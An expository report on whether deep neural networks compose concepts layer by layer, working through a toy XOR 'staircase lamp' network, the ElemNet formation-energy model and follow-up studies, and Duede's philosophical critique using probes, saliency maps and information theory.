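# Do deep networks compose concepts layer by layer into domain knowledge?

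## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. A common explanation of why such networks do well is that the early layers detect simple features of the input and the later layers combine these into increasingly abstract concepts. Some scientists also take the end result to be knowledge of a domain. A well-known case is ElemNet, a network that predicts the energies of chemical compounds from the elements they contain. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2023) accepts that the layers of such a network transform information, but argues that nobody has yet justified describing this as composing concepts.

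### How a layered network works

In a feed-forward network, information flows only from input to output. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A layer is a row of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most popular choice. It leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the outputs of a layer's units are its activations.

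If f₁ stands for what the first layer does, f₂ for the second and so on up to the last layer, f_L, then the whole network is

f(x) = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Function composition means applying one function to the output of another. Every layered network does this by construction, so deep networks "compose" in a trivial sense. The ReLU matters even here, because a stack of linear operations is just another linear operation, as Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning*. Without a non-linear step, extra layers would add nothing.

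A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor makes a usable toy example. The lamp burns when exactly one of the two switches is up. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. No single weighted sum with a cut-off can predict the lamp. The cut-off can't be below zero, because the lamp is off when both switches are down. Each weight alone has to exceed the cut-off. But then the two weights together exceed it as well, and the prediction for both switches up comes out wrong. Two hidden units are enough to fix this:

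h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The unit h₁ counts the switches that are up, h₂ is 1 only when both are up, and the output is 1 when exactly one is up and 0 otherwise.

These weights were worked out by hand. In a real network, a training procedure sets them. It measures the error on a set of examples, computes how the error would change if each weight grew by a tiny amount, shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. LeCun and colleagues say that a typical system in 2015 had up to hundreds of millions of weights, and they consider the key aspect of deep learning to be that engineers don't design the features. The question in this report arises because nobody specifies what the hidden units should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

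### Words for what is inside

A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. The feature of h₂ is "both switches up".

To find out whether a layer carries some property, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. A linear probe on the lamp network's hidden layer can detect whether the lamp is on, which no linear probe can do from the raw switch positions. No probe of any kind on that layer can identify *which* switch is up when only one is, since both cases give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the layer, but not that the network uses it.

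In an intervention, researchers change or remove an internal state and observe the effect downstream. Setting h₂ to zero changes the output from 0 to 2 when both switches are up, but doesn't change it in the other three cases.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, which makes it harder to interpret units one at a time. For example, two units whose values may be positive or negative can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the two values, 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. With two present, their readings drop to ½, and with all three, every reading is zero. The first unit's value changes for all three features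 and the second's for two, so neither unit corresponds to a single feature. Bengio and colleagues had already described distributed representations, in which several active features together stand for a concept and each feature takes part in many concepts, but superposition also involves having more features than units.

The word "representation" has two uses, and much of the dispute depends on the difference between them. Duede separates a functional use, common in neuroscience and AI research, from a relational use, common in the philosophy of science. A functional representation is an internal state described by what it does inside the network, as when we say that h₂ pulls the output down by two. A relational representation is an internal state that stands for a particular aspect of the target system, the part of the world that the model is about. For example, h₂ stands for both switches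 on the staircase being up. Duede accepts the functional use. He also accepts that input and output layers represent things relationally, because scientists assign those numbers to measured quantities such as height or weight, but he questions whether hidden layers do. The relational reading of h₂ is easy to justify in the lamp network, which has only two hidden units and weights that anyone can see, but such a reading needs an argument in a network with millions of learned weights.

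### The history of the hierarchy view

The idea that layers build concepts comes from research on representation learning, where the aim is for an algorithm to find useful features in raw data so that engineers don't have to design them. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) has an early version of the idea. It starts with very local detectors, adds one or two layers that combine them into detectors of corners and line segments, and continues up to concepts as abstract as "human" or "Riemann integral". The paper was partly about brains, and its stated hypothesis was that brains represent higher-level abstractions through deeper computations.

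Bengio and colleagues were more careful about what they were assuming. Their review lists general assumptions about the world that a learning algorithm might exploit. One is that the concepts useful for describing the world form a hierarchy, in which more abstract concepts can be defined in terms of less abstract ones. This is an assumption about the world and our descriptions of it, not a measurement of a network. When the review turns to networks, it says that depth "can lead to" abstract representations. It also notes that engineers build some of the abstraction into convolutional networks, the standard design for images, by hand. They use pooling, which merges neighbouring responses so that small shifts of the image make no difference. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) has nearly the same sentence about depth, but there deep architectures "lead to" abstract representations. This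 may just be a shorter wording, but it turns a possibility into a regularity without new evidence.

Later writers quote the version of the claim in LeCun and colleagues. In an image network, the first layer typically detects edges at particular places and angles, the second detects motifs (particular arrangements of edges), the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and further layers would detect whole objects as combinations of parts. Their reason is that many natural signals are themselves hierarchies. Images are built up from edges to objects in this way, and speech and text have a similar hierarchy, from sounds through syllables and words to sentences. It's plausible that a network trained on such data will learn this structure, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

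In their conference tutorial *Deep Learning*, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015) argued for building compositionality into machine-learning models by comparison with human language. The comparison makes it easy to confuse composition of concepts with composition of functions. In language, the meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". This is composition of concepts, in which simpler meaningful parts combine into a new whole and help determine what it means. Function composition does not guarantee that the parts mean anything or that they help determine the meaning of the whole.

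Bengio and colleagues report evidence that stacking feature-learning layers often gave better results, judged by classification error, the quality of generated samples, or how little the features changed when the input shifted. These criteria measure how useful the layers were. LeCun and colleagues mention a comparison in which the high-level units of a convolutional network explained half of the variance in the responses of sets of 160 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The resemblance is striking, but two systems can respond similarly even if neither assembled its responses from parts.

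The textbook *Deep learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) made this view part of the definition of the field, describing computers that understand the world through a hierarchy of concepts and learn complicated concepts by building them out of simpler ones. The opening chapter illustrates this with a network that takes pixels as input. The first hidden layer finds edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels, the second finds corners and contours as collections of edges, and the third finds object parts as collections of corners and contours. The output is "car", "person" or "animal".

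The same chapter qualifies this picture. It says a network can also be seen as a program with many steps, where each layer is like the state of a computer's memory partway through. Some of what a layer holds may then be like a counter or a pointer, which helps to organise the processing and has nothing to do with the content of the input. The chapter also warns that the number of computational steps can differ from the number of conceptual levels. Suppose that one eye in a photograph of a face is in shadow. A system may detect the visible eye, infer from it that there is a face, and infer from the face that there must be a second eye. The concepts have only two levels, eyes and faces, but the computation goes up and down between them, possibly many times. So even on the textbook's own account, you can't tell how abstract a layer's content is from the layer's number.

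### Three claims in one

"Deep networks compose concepts layer by layer into domain knowledge" contains several claims that can be true or false separately, so it helps to name each one.

- **The combination claim:** later layers respond to combinations of inputs, and not only to inputs one by one.
- **The composition claim:** these responses are built from meaningful contents of earlier layers.
- **The knowledge claim:** the result is correct content about the target system, and it holds beyond the particular training examples.

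The combination claim is the weakest because almost any network with a non-linear step satisfies it. The output of h₂ is not a sum of separate contributions from each switch, and the part that no such sum can capture is an interaction between the inputs. Even an untrained network with random weights will normally have interactions. A stronger version of the claim is that interactions *grow* from layer to layer in a trained network, which could be false. Even if it is true, it does not establish what, if anything, the responses mean.

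The composition claim asks for more, and the outputs of a network can't establish it. Here is another network for the staircase lamp:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This network gives the same answer as the earlier one in all four cases. One of its hidden units responds when only the first switch is up, and the other when only the second is up. Nothing in it counts switches, and no unit responds to both being up. Two networks can therefore give the same answers about the lamp through different intermediate contents, so finding out which contents a network builds on requires looking inside it. There may also be no contents worth naming, because a trained network might reach the right answer through thousands of small adjustments, none of which corresponds to a conceptual primitive (a simple, meaningful content from which more complex ones could be built).

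The knowledge claim is the strongest, at least as people usually intend it, because it takes in the other two and adds that the contents are right. Suppose an electrician rewires the staircase so that the lamp burns when either switch is up, or both. The first lamp network still computes "both up" from the switch positions and still subtracts two. Its composition is intact, and its answer for both switches up is now wrong. Or suppose that the training examples never included a case with both switches up. Then the plain sum x₁ + x₂ fits every example, and it predicts a value of 2 for the missing case. A good fit to the examples is compatible with having missed how the staircase works. (The reverse can happen as well: a network with a single hidden layer might hold correct content about its domain without having built it up in stages.)

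All of this carries over to language models, though most of the history above concerns image networks, which in 2015 had 10 to 20 layers. Most current language models are transformers, and Duede holds that his main claims apply unchanged to them. A transformer turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers. Each layer then moves information between positions in the text and applies a small feed-forward network at every position. The layers run in order from first to last each time the model produces the next piece of text. The word "later" still needs some caution, because each layer adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it, so a late layer can draw directly on the result of a very early one. The model also takes each piece of text it produces back in as input, so a result from the last layer can reach the first layer on the next pass.

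Measurements of interactions at each layer help assess the combination claim. Assessing the composition claim requires theory about when training finds the right parts, experiments in which researchers know those parts in advance, and probes and interventions inside image networks and language models. Assessing the knowledge claim requires comparing the internal features of a scientific network with what chemists or biologists have established independently.

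## The chemistry network behind the claim

ElemNet is a good case for studying what a network can learn by itself because its input contains almost no chemistry. Jha, Ward and colleagues (2018) trained it to predict a compound's formation energy from only the proportions of its elements. They then examined three of its layers and concluded that it had learned essential domain knowledge, which is the kind of conclusion Duede questions. The network's predictions are fairly strong evidence of such knowledge, but the evidence from its layers is much weaker.

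### Predicting energy from proportions

The input is a list of 86 numbers, one for each element in the data, giving that element's share of the compound's atoms. For aluminium oxide, Al₂O₃, the entry for aluminium is 0.4, the entry for oxygen is 0.6, and the other 84 entries are zero. The list doesn't include chemical facts such as sodium's resemblance to potassium or oxygen's tendency to take up two electrons. The output is the compound's formation enthalpy, the energy change when it forms from its elements, in electronvolts per atom (eV/atom). A negative value means forming the compound releases energy.

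The training values come from the Open Quantum Materials Database, which contains energies calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method. The database covered about 275,000 compositions at the time. Since one composition can crystallise in several structures, Jha and colleagues kept only the lowest formation enthalpy for each composition. They also removed extreme outliers and all pure elements, whose formation enthalpy is zero by definition. This left 256,622 compounds, most with three elements.

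The best network had 17 layers, narrowing from 1,024 units in each of the first four to a single output. Jha and colleagues split the data into ten parts and used each part once as the test set for a network trained on the rest. The average error was 0.050 eV/atom, whereas always guessing the average enthalpy would give about 0.55. For comparison, they also trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest received the same proportions as ElemNet, and the other received 145 attributes that materials scientists had designed by hand, such as statistics on the properties of the elements in the compound.

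| Model and input | Ordinary test | Titanium–oxygen test | Na–Fe–Mn–O test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElemNet, proportions | 0.050 | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Random forest, 145 attributes | 0.071 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Random forest, proportions | 0.157 | 0.323 | 0.405 |

*Average errors in eV/atom.*

The last two columns matter more for the knowledge claim. In the titanium–oxygen test, Jha and colleagues withheld all 561 compounds containing both elements, trained on everything else, and then tested on the withheld compounds. In the other test, they withheld the 96 compounds made up only of sodium, iron, manganese and oxygen. ElemNet's training data for the titanium–oxygen test included compounds with either element, but none with both. It still did better than both forests, so some of what it learned carries over to new combinations, but its error nearly tripled, so a good part does not.

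The error fell quickly as the researchers added layers, up to 17, and then levelled off. To beat the forest with hand-made attributes, a network needed ten layers and data on only about 4,000 compounds. These results show that a deep network was useful for this task, but they don't show what the extra layers contributed.

### What appeared in the layers

To find out how ElemNet reached this accuracy, Jha and colleagues gave the trained network two small sets of inputs and recorded the activations in layers 1, 2 and 8. One set contained pure elements from the main groups, the columns of the periodic table where chemical behaviour is most regular. The other contained one-to-one compounds of a group I or II metal with sulfur or chlorine. The researchers then reduced each layer's activations to two numbers per input using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the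 activations vary most. Inputs plotted close together have similar activations, at least along those two directions.

In the first layer, elements of the same group lay close together. The alkali metals appeared in the order of their rows in the periodic table, from lithium to caesium, with hydrogen in front. Bismuth lay near lead and thallium, neighbouring metals in the table. Boron, a metalloid, lay apart from aluminium, gallium and indium, the metals below it. In the second layer the groups were still visible, but the order within them was less clear. By the eighth layer the periodic pattern had almost disappeared.

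It helps to work out what the first-layer plot compares. Let wᵢ be the list of weights that connect element i to the first layer's 1,024 units, and b the list of constants for those units. A pure element has a 1 in its own slot and zeros everywhere else, so its activations are

h(i) = ReLU(wᵢ + b)

The plot therefore compares the elements' weights. Two elements lie close together if training has given them similar weights, which makes sense if swapping one for the other usually changes the enthalpy very little. The weights start out random and the input has no information about groups or rows, so the pattern must come from the energies. The network has learned similarity between elements, but at this point it has not combined simpler contents into anything.

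The compounds need a second formula. For a one-to-one compound of elements A and B, the first layer gives

h(AB) = ReLU(½w_A + ½w_B + b)

Jha and colleagues found that compounds like LiCl lay closer to compounds like MgCl than to compounds like MgS, and they related these distances to chemical similarity. Part of this follows from the format of the input. LiCl and MgCl both contain chlorine, so the chlorine terms cancel when we compare them, whereas LiCl and MgS have no element in common. In an untrained network with independent random weights, the distance between LiCl and MgS would typically be about 1.4 times the distance between LiCl and MgCl, before the ReLU. An untrained network would have been an easy control here, and the study did not include one. (For the pure elements it matters less, since random weights would show no periodic groups except by chance.)

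### Charge balance in the later layers

In the second layer, compounds like LiCl were instead closest to compounds like MgS. Jha and colleagues suggest charge balance as the reason. Lithium tends to give up one electron and chlorine to take one up, while magnesium gives up two and sulfur takes up two. These numbers match in LiCl and MgS but not in one-to-one LiS and MgCl, and such mismatched compounds should have less negative formation enthalpies.

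This is the staircase lamp in reverse. If the first switch is up for a group II metal and down for a group I metal, and the second is up for sulfur and down for chlorine, the compound is balanced when both switches are in the same position. A layer that places the balanced compounds together therefore reflects an interaction between the metal and the non-metal, which supports the combination claim. But the interaction could have appeared in earlier layers too, since the lamp network had one in its first hidden layer.

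It's less clear that the network represents charge balance itself. The balanced compounds also have more negative enthalpies, and enthalpy is what the network has to predict. Any accurate network must give compounds with similar enthalpies similar values at its single output. Comparing balanced and unbalanced compounds with the same enthalpy could show whether the grouping reflects charge balance or just enthalpy. If they still formed separate groups, charge balance would be the better description.

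The results from the eighth layer are inconclusive. Jha and colleagues report that some "I-VI and II-VI" compounds lay together there, with more exceptions to the rule than before. Taken literally, this groups compounds like LiS with compounds like MgS. Both contain sulfur, but only MgS is charge-balanced. "I-VI" may be a mistake for "I-VII", since the surrounding text is about balanced compounds. Even with that correction, barium sulfide lay far from calcium sulfide, and the beryllium compounds formed a separate group.

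Some of ElemNet's predictions also suggest that it has not learned a general rule of charge balance. Jha and colleagues used it to screen about 450 million hypothetical compositions for stable compounds. The results included KF₆, NaF₈ and OF₉, which they call unlikely given the charges that these elements usually take. The results for three-element compounds looked more sensible. They included NaY₂F₇ and KY₂F₇, which are charge-balanced and which chemists had already made. So ElemNet seems to have learned something that often agrees with charge balance but fails in compounds with a very high share of fluorine.

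The disappearance of the periodic pattern by layer 8 is also hard to interpret. Two directions capture only part of the activity of 256 units, so the groups may still be present in other directions, where a probe could find them. Pure elements are also an odd choice of input, because the researchers had removed them from the training data. The network's deeper activations for pure lithium, which it never saw in training, may not reflect how it processes lithium in compounds.

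Dropout may also have affected the plot of layer 8. ElemNet used dropout, which switches off a random share of units, to prevent overfitting during training. Gupta, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cross-property deep transfer learning framework for enhanced predictive analytics* that the original model kept dropout on during testing as well, so the same input gave different activations each time. The dropout steps come after layers 4 and 7, so they couldn't have affected the first two plots.

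Jha and colleagues conclude that the activations demonstrate the power of deep networks "to learn essential domain knowledge without specially-designed inputs". The analysis had a good built-in control, since the input contained nothing about the periodic table. But it had no untrained network for comparison and no plots from a second training run. It also had no intervention, so we don't know whether ElemNet uses the apparent charge-balance pattern. Someone could test this by removing the direction in layer 2 that separates balanced from unbalanced compounds and checking whether the predictions for salts get worse.

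### Periodic groups in much simpler models

Simple models can group elements too, so the ability doesn't require a deep network. *Learning simple heuristic rules for classifying materials based on chemical composition* (2025) describes a classifier with a single learned number for each element and no information about the periodic table. In 13 of the 17 columns in the data, the classifier learned numbers with the same sign for all the elements. If signs were coin flips, all the signs in a column of four elements would match only one time in eight.

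*Interpretation of Crystal Energy Landscapes with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Zu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with only two non-linear layers. The network learns a short list of numbers for each element, averages the lists according to the compound's proportions, and passes the average through adjustable curves. Here too, the learned lists follow periodic trends. With ten numbers per element, the error on formation energy was 0.155 eV/atom. That is three times ElemNet's error, but the data came from a different and smaller database, so the difference doesn't show how much depth helps.

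The patterns also depend on what the model predicts. *Composition-Weighted Symbolic Regression for General-Purpose Property Prediction* (2026) presents models that learn a few weights per element while searching for a compact formula. The weights show clear groups in the periodic table, but the groups differ between tasks, such as predicting whether a material is a metal or whether it forms a glass. Such a model learns which elements are interchangeable for a given property. This is correct chemistry, and it partly overlaps with the periodic table.

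In *Is domain knowledge necessary for machine learning materials properties?* (2020), Murdock, Kauwe and colleagues tested how much it helps to include chemical knowledge in the input. They trained small networks with two hidden layers to predict properties such as band gap, formation energy and stiffness, and varied how the input described the elements. Some descriptions used expert knowledge, one used raw proportions, as in ElemNet, and one gave each element a list of 200 random numbers. With plenty of data, the best descriptions performed about equally well, and the raw proportions often did about as well as they did. For some properties, the random numbers did better than the proportions.

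This supports Jha and colleagues' practical point that a large dataset can replace hand-made features. It also weakens the argument that high accuracy is evidence for the value of depth, because these networks had only two layers. Expert descriptions still had an advantage when data was scarce. They also had an advantage when the researchers withheld every compound of some element, a test that used a simple linear method. Withheld elements are a problem for a network like ElemNet because an element that never occurs in training always has an input of zero. The prediction error therefore never changes its weights, which keep their random starting values. A chemist who has never worked with rubidium can still infer a lot from its place below potassium in the periodic table. ElemNet can't do this, and its tests on withheld compounds don't reveal the problem because every element in them also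 occurred in the training data.

### Do the later layers contain more chemistry?

Gupta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They retrained ElemNet with newer software, more data and no dropout, which reduced the error to about 0.037 eV/atom. Then they used its layers' activations as inputs to new models of other properties, from band gaps to elastic constants, for which less data was available. They also tried training ElemNet itself further on each new property. For 38 of 39 calculated properties, the best model that reused ElemNet was more accurate than the best model trained from scratch on element proportions. When the models trained from scratch could also use hand-made attributes, the best model that reused ElemNet was still more accurate in 27 cases. Training on formation energy evidently produces something that helps predict other properties, which is better evidence of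 domain knowledge than the plots.

However, Gupta and colleagues found that features from the first four layers worked significantly better than features from later ones, and that using the last hidden layer was the worst of all the ways they tried to reuse the network. They suggest that later layers become more specific to the original task. If each layer added more general knowledge of chemistry, features from later layers would probably work better. But the first four layers are also the widest, with 1,024 units each against 32 in the last hidden layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of how much information a layer can hold.

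A more recent study includes the layer-by-layer probes and the untrained control that the ElemNet analysis lacked, though for different networks. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, examined ORB-v3 and UMA-S, two networks that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. They ran 154,875 crystals through each network and trained probes on every layer to predict nine properties, five of which were not used in the networks' training. They then repeated the procedure with randomly reinitialised weights. Training made an especially large difference for band gap, crystal symmetry class and a measure of stability, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the results for at least these three properties.

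The progression across layers resembles what Jha and colleagues described. In the early layers, an atom's nearest neighbours in activation space were always atoms of the same element, and this grouping weakened with depth. Band gap became easier to predict in deeper layers. Density and stiffness, which depend mainly on composition and packing, were easiest to predict in early layers and became harder to predict later. So the best layer for prediction depends on the property, and knowledge doesn't simply accumulate with depth.

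Some of this order is built into the design. In these networks, atoms exchange information with their neighbours at each step, so early layers should mostly reflect the element and later ones more of its surroundings. ElemNet has no such steps, and its first layer receives the proportions of all the elements at once. These findings come from probes, which don't show whether the network uses the properties, or whether it computed those found in later layers from those found in earlier ones.

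### Do the predictions follow the chemistry?

Another test for domain knowledge is whether the predictions obey rules that chemists know. In *XElemNet*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used the retrained version of ElemNet to predict the energy of mixtures for all 3,655 pairs of the 86 elements. Each pair had 19 mixtures, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. For pairs that usually form salts and similar compounds, they compared the mixture with the lowest predicted energy to the one expected from the elements' usual charges. The expected mixture is half sodium for sodium and chlorine, and one third calcium for calcium and chlorine.

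ElemNet did very well on combinations of alkali metals with halogens, the family that includes table salt. Its predicted formation energies formed a V shape, with the lowest point at or near a one-to-one ratio. Its predictions were also close to expectation for most other combinations of metals from the first two groups with halogens or the oxygen group. It did worst on combinations of the boron group with the nitrogen group. It predicted a positive formation energy for boron phosphide (BP), a stable compound with a formation energy of −0.524 eV/atom in newer data. It also predicted that KN₄, which chemists don't recognise as a stable compound, might be stable.

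Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on BP to the training data, which contained only 54 two-element compounds from these two groups. BP was missing, while BP₃ and B₃P were present with positive energies. This explanation is reasonable, but a general rule about charges would have predicted BP, because boron and phosphorus usually have matching charges of three. ElemNet's prediction followed the nearby examples instead. It may have learned many local regularities that agree with the rule where data is plentiful.

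Wang and colleagues also trained a decision tree to imitate ElemNet's predictions and ranked the elements by their importance in the tree. Fluorine, oxygen and chlorine came near the top, as expected for such reactive elements. The tree describes how the predictions vary with the input, but as with the two lamp networks, we can't tell from matching outputs what the hidden layers compute. Wang and colleagues leave analyzing the activations to future work.

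The most serious challenge comes from *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020). A compound can release a lot of energy when it forms and still be unstable, because it can break up into other compounds that together have even lower energy. Suppose a compound has a formation enthalpy of −1.00 eV/atom, and a mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has −1.05 eV/atom. The compound is then unstable by 0.05 eV/atom. An error of 0.1 eV/atom is small compared with the formation enthalpy, but it can easily make the compound appear stable.

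Bartel and colleagues trained six models that use only composition, including ElemNet, on 85,014 compounds from another database, the Materials Project. The compounds' formation enthalpies averaged −1.42 eV/atom, while the enthalpy differences that determine stability averaged only 0.06 eV/atom. All the published models predicted formation enthalpy much better than a simple baseline. But five of the six models, including ElemNet, correctly classified between 58% and 65% of compounds as stable or unstable, when labeling every compound unstable would have been correct for 60%.

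They also ran a test closer to the search for new materials. They withheld all compounds of lithium, manganese, oxygen and one further metal from a set of seven, retrained the models, and gave them 13,659 candidates, nine of which were stable according to the database. ElemNet marked 556 candidates as stable and found two of the nine. The other models found one each. A random selection of 556 candidates would include two or more of the nine about one time in twenty, so even ElemNet's slightly better result may be luck.

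This seems to conflict with the ElemNet study, where the network reproduced the stable regions of the titanium–oxygen and sodium–manganese–oxygen systems better than the random forests did. But the network could reproduce the general shape of those regions and still be unreliable about individual compounds. Jha and colleagues compared it with weaker models on two systems, and it missed the titanium-rich stable compounds. Its average error on the withheld titanium–oxygen compounds was 0.138 eV/atom, more than twice the average difference that decides stability in Bartel and colleagues' data.

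ElemNet's knowledge therefore seems to be real but coarse. It captures which elements resemble each other and which kinds of combination release a lot of energy, but it mostly fails to distinguish between chemically similar compounds, as chemists need to do when looking for new materials. Part of the difficulty is that ElemNet receives only a compound's composition. When Bartel and colleagues tested a network that also receives the positions of the atoms, it found five of the nine stable compounds among the 267 that the database listed for this family, and wrongly labeled six others stable. No composition-only model found more than three of the nine. The comparison somewhat favors the structural network, because it received the correct crystal structures, which are unknown for compounds that nobody has made yet.

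## Why transforming information may not be composing concepts

The researchers who trained ElemNet concluded from studying its layers that it had learned chemistry. Duede resists this conclusion. His case is strong against the evidence he considers, but he leaves out the kinds of evidence most likely to counter it.

### Duede's argument

The argument is about what we are entitled to say, and it goes roughly like this:

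1. To compose concepts of chemistry, a network needs internal states that stand for aspects of compounds, and later states that stand for more complex aspects because of what the earlier ones stand for. This is relational representation.
2. Scientists decide what the input and output numbers measure, but nobody does this for the hidden layers.
3. What researchers usually find out about a hidden layer is its functional role, which doesn't settle what a state stands for, if it stands for anything.
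4. So anyone who moves from the functional description to the relational one owes a reason.

Duede considers and rejects three possible reasons for thinking that deep networks compose concepts layer by layer: that networks resemble the visual cortex, that experiments have found concepts in the layers, and that networks are composed functions. He concludes only that the claim lacks support, not that it is false.

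The comparison with the brain goes back to the late 1950s, when researchers began searching for the "preferred stimulus" of individual cells in the visual cortex. According to *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), that search reflected the dominant theory of the time, that single cells represent particular objects or people, such as one's grandmother. Early attempts to explain artificial networks adopted the same approach, looking for the meaning of single units.

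Duede's own distinction explains why the likeness proves little. Neuroscientists who call a cell an edge detector are describing its response, so even a perfect likeness would justify only a functional description of the network. The idea of one cell per concept doesn't carry over well either. *ANNs and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the evidence for single-unit concepts in artificial networks very weak, because the units often respond only weakly to the concept and don't play its role. The comparison also risks circularity, since some researchers now use image networks to model the visual cortex. ElemNet doesn't process images, so it's unclear why facts about vision would be evidence about its layers.

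The experimental evidence that Duede examines consists mainly of saliency maps. A saliency map shows which parts of an input a network's answer depends on. In the simplest version, researchers compute how much the output f would change if each input number xᵢ changed by a tiny amount,

saliency of xᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

and colour the image accordingly. If the map for "dog" lights up on the ears and the snout, it's tempting to say that the network recognises dogs by composing ears and snouts.

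The staircase lamp shows what is wrong with this. One of the two lamp networks counts the switches that are up, and the other compares the two switches. Suppose only the first switch is up. In both networks, nudging either switch changes the output by exactly the size of the nudge, so both maps give each switch a value of 1. The maps are identical even though the networks build on different contents. With images, a bright patch on the ear also shows where the network is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the ear's shape, texture or colour.

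Some maps depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that certain popular methods still produced very similar maps. These maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges in the picture, which are there regardless of the network. Maps of the plain slopes did change, so not every method fails this way. Duede adds that networks often rely on shortcuts and that tiny changes to an image can fool them, which makes it doubtful that the highlighted region matches one of our concepts.

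Finally, layers don't necessarily represent the target system in increasingly complex ways just because the input represents it and each layer is a function of the one before. Duede's counterexample is a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph represents the painting and the painting represents the orchard, but it doesn't follow that the photograph represents the orchard. Likewise, a chain of functions guarantees only that each step depends on the last, not that each step represents what the input does.

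Duede revised the paper in March 2025 and restated its conclusion. In both versions, he holds that a network as a whole represents its target relationally. The 2023 abstract also described networks as highly idealized models. In the revised abstract, he writes instead that we have no good reason, in general, to believe that they contain "locally semantically decomposable representations", and that their capacity to represent is "largely global". A decomposable representation would divide into parts, each with its own place in the network and its own meaning, as in the lamp network that counts switches. A global representation is accurate as a whole, but no part of it is responsible for a particular aspect of the target. This claim is more precise than the one about idealization, and more useful here because experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

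### What layers can do without concepts

The photograph may still carry information about the orchard, such as how many trees the painter saw. Information theory explains precisely how information passes along such a chain and why later layers can't add any.

The mutual information between two things measures, in bits, how much knowing one of them reduces our uncertainty about the other. Let x be the input, z₁ and z₂ the activations of two successive layers, and y any property of interest. The data processing inequality states that

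I(y; z₂) ≤ I(y; z₁) ≤ I(y; x)

The network computes z₂ from z₁ alone, so anything you could learn about y from z₂ you could also learn from z₁ by computing z₂ yourself. The same holds if y is the input. For this to hold in a transformer, where each layer adds its result to what it received, "layer" has to mean everything the network passes on at that point.

Here are the numbers for the lamp network that counts switches, if all four positions of the switches are equally likely:

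| | Switch positions | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the positions | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Can a linear probe detect the lamp? | No | Yes | Yes |

The hidden layer loses half a bit because it no longer distinguishes which switch is up when only one is. The switch positions already contain all the information about the lamp, and the later layers only put that information into a form that a simpler reader can use. Similarly, Badger (2022) found in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* that deeper layers of untrained image networks represent the input less accurately, because different inputs end up with nearly the same activations.

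The inequality limits how much information the activations can carry about a particular compound, but not how much knowledge of chemistry the weights can hold. It assumes a reader who already knows how the inputs and the property are related. Someone who knew quantum mechanics perfectly and had unlimited time could work out a good deal about aluminium oxide from its formula. ElemNet starts without any such knowledge, and what it acquires in training is stored in its weights.

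If information about a property can't grow from layer to layer, a rising probe accuracy has to mean that the property is becoming easier to read. How much of an achievement is that? Less than it seems, by a result in Cover's *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965). Take N points, each described by D numbers, and split them into two classes in every possible way. Cover counted how many of these splits a weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce:

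2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula assumes that the points don't line up in special ways, such as three on one line in a plane.

For the four positions of two switches, N = 4 and D = 2, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 splits in total. The two left out are the staircase lamp and its reverse, in which the lamp is on when the switches agree. With a third number for each position, the count rises to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which includes every split.

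The third number needn't mean anything. Take a unit with arbitrary weights:

r = ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.5)

The unit's output r is 0 when both switches are down, 0.2 or 0.4 when one is up, and 1.1 when both are up. Although nobody trained the unit to help detect the lamp's state, a probe that receives x₁, x₂ and r can now detect it perfectly by checking whether x₁ + x₂ − 2r is greater than 0.1.

The effect is much larger with more points. For 1,000 examples with random labels, a separating rule with 450 adjustable weights exists about one time in a thousand. With 500 weights, one exists half the time, and with 550, all but about one time in a thousand. ElemNet's first layer turns 86 numbers into 1,024, which would make many distinctions easier to draw even if the layer's weights were random.

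Cover's theorem is about fitting a given set of points, whereas researchers usually test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on, which rules out pure memorisation. But random units can also help with new examples, because they provide non-linear combinations that a linear probe can't form by itself. So the fact that a property is easier to read from a later layer than from the input isn't by itself evidence of learning, let alone of concepts. However, the theorem doesn't explain improvements when layers get narrower, as most of ElemNet's do. If a probe does better on 64 units than on the 1,024 units of an earlier layer, training has probably arranged the information usefully.

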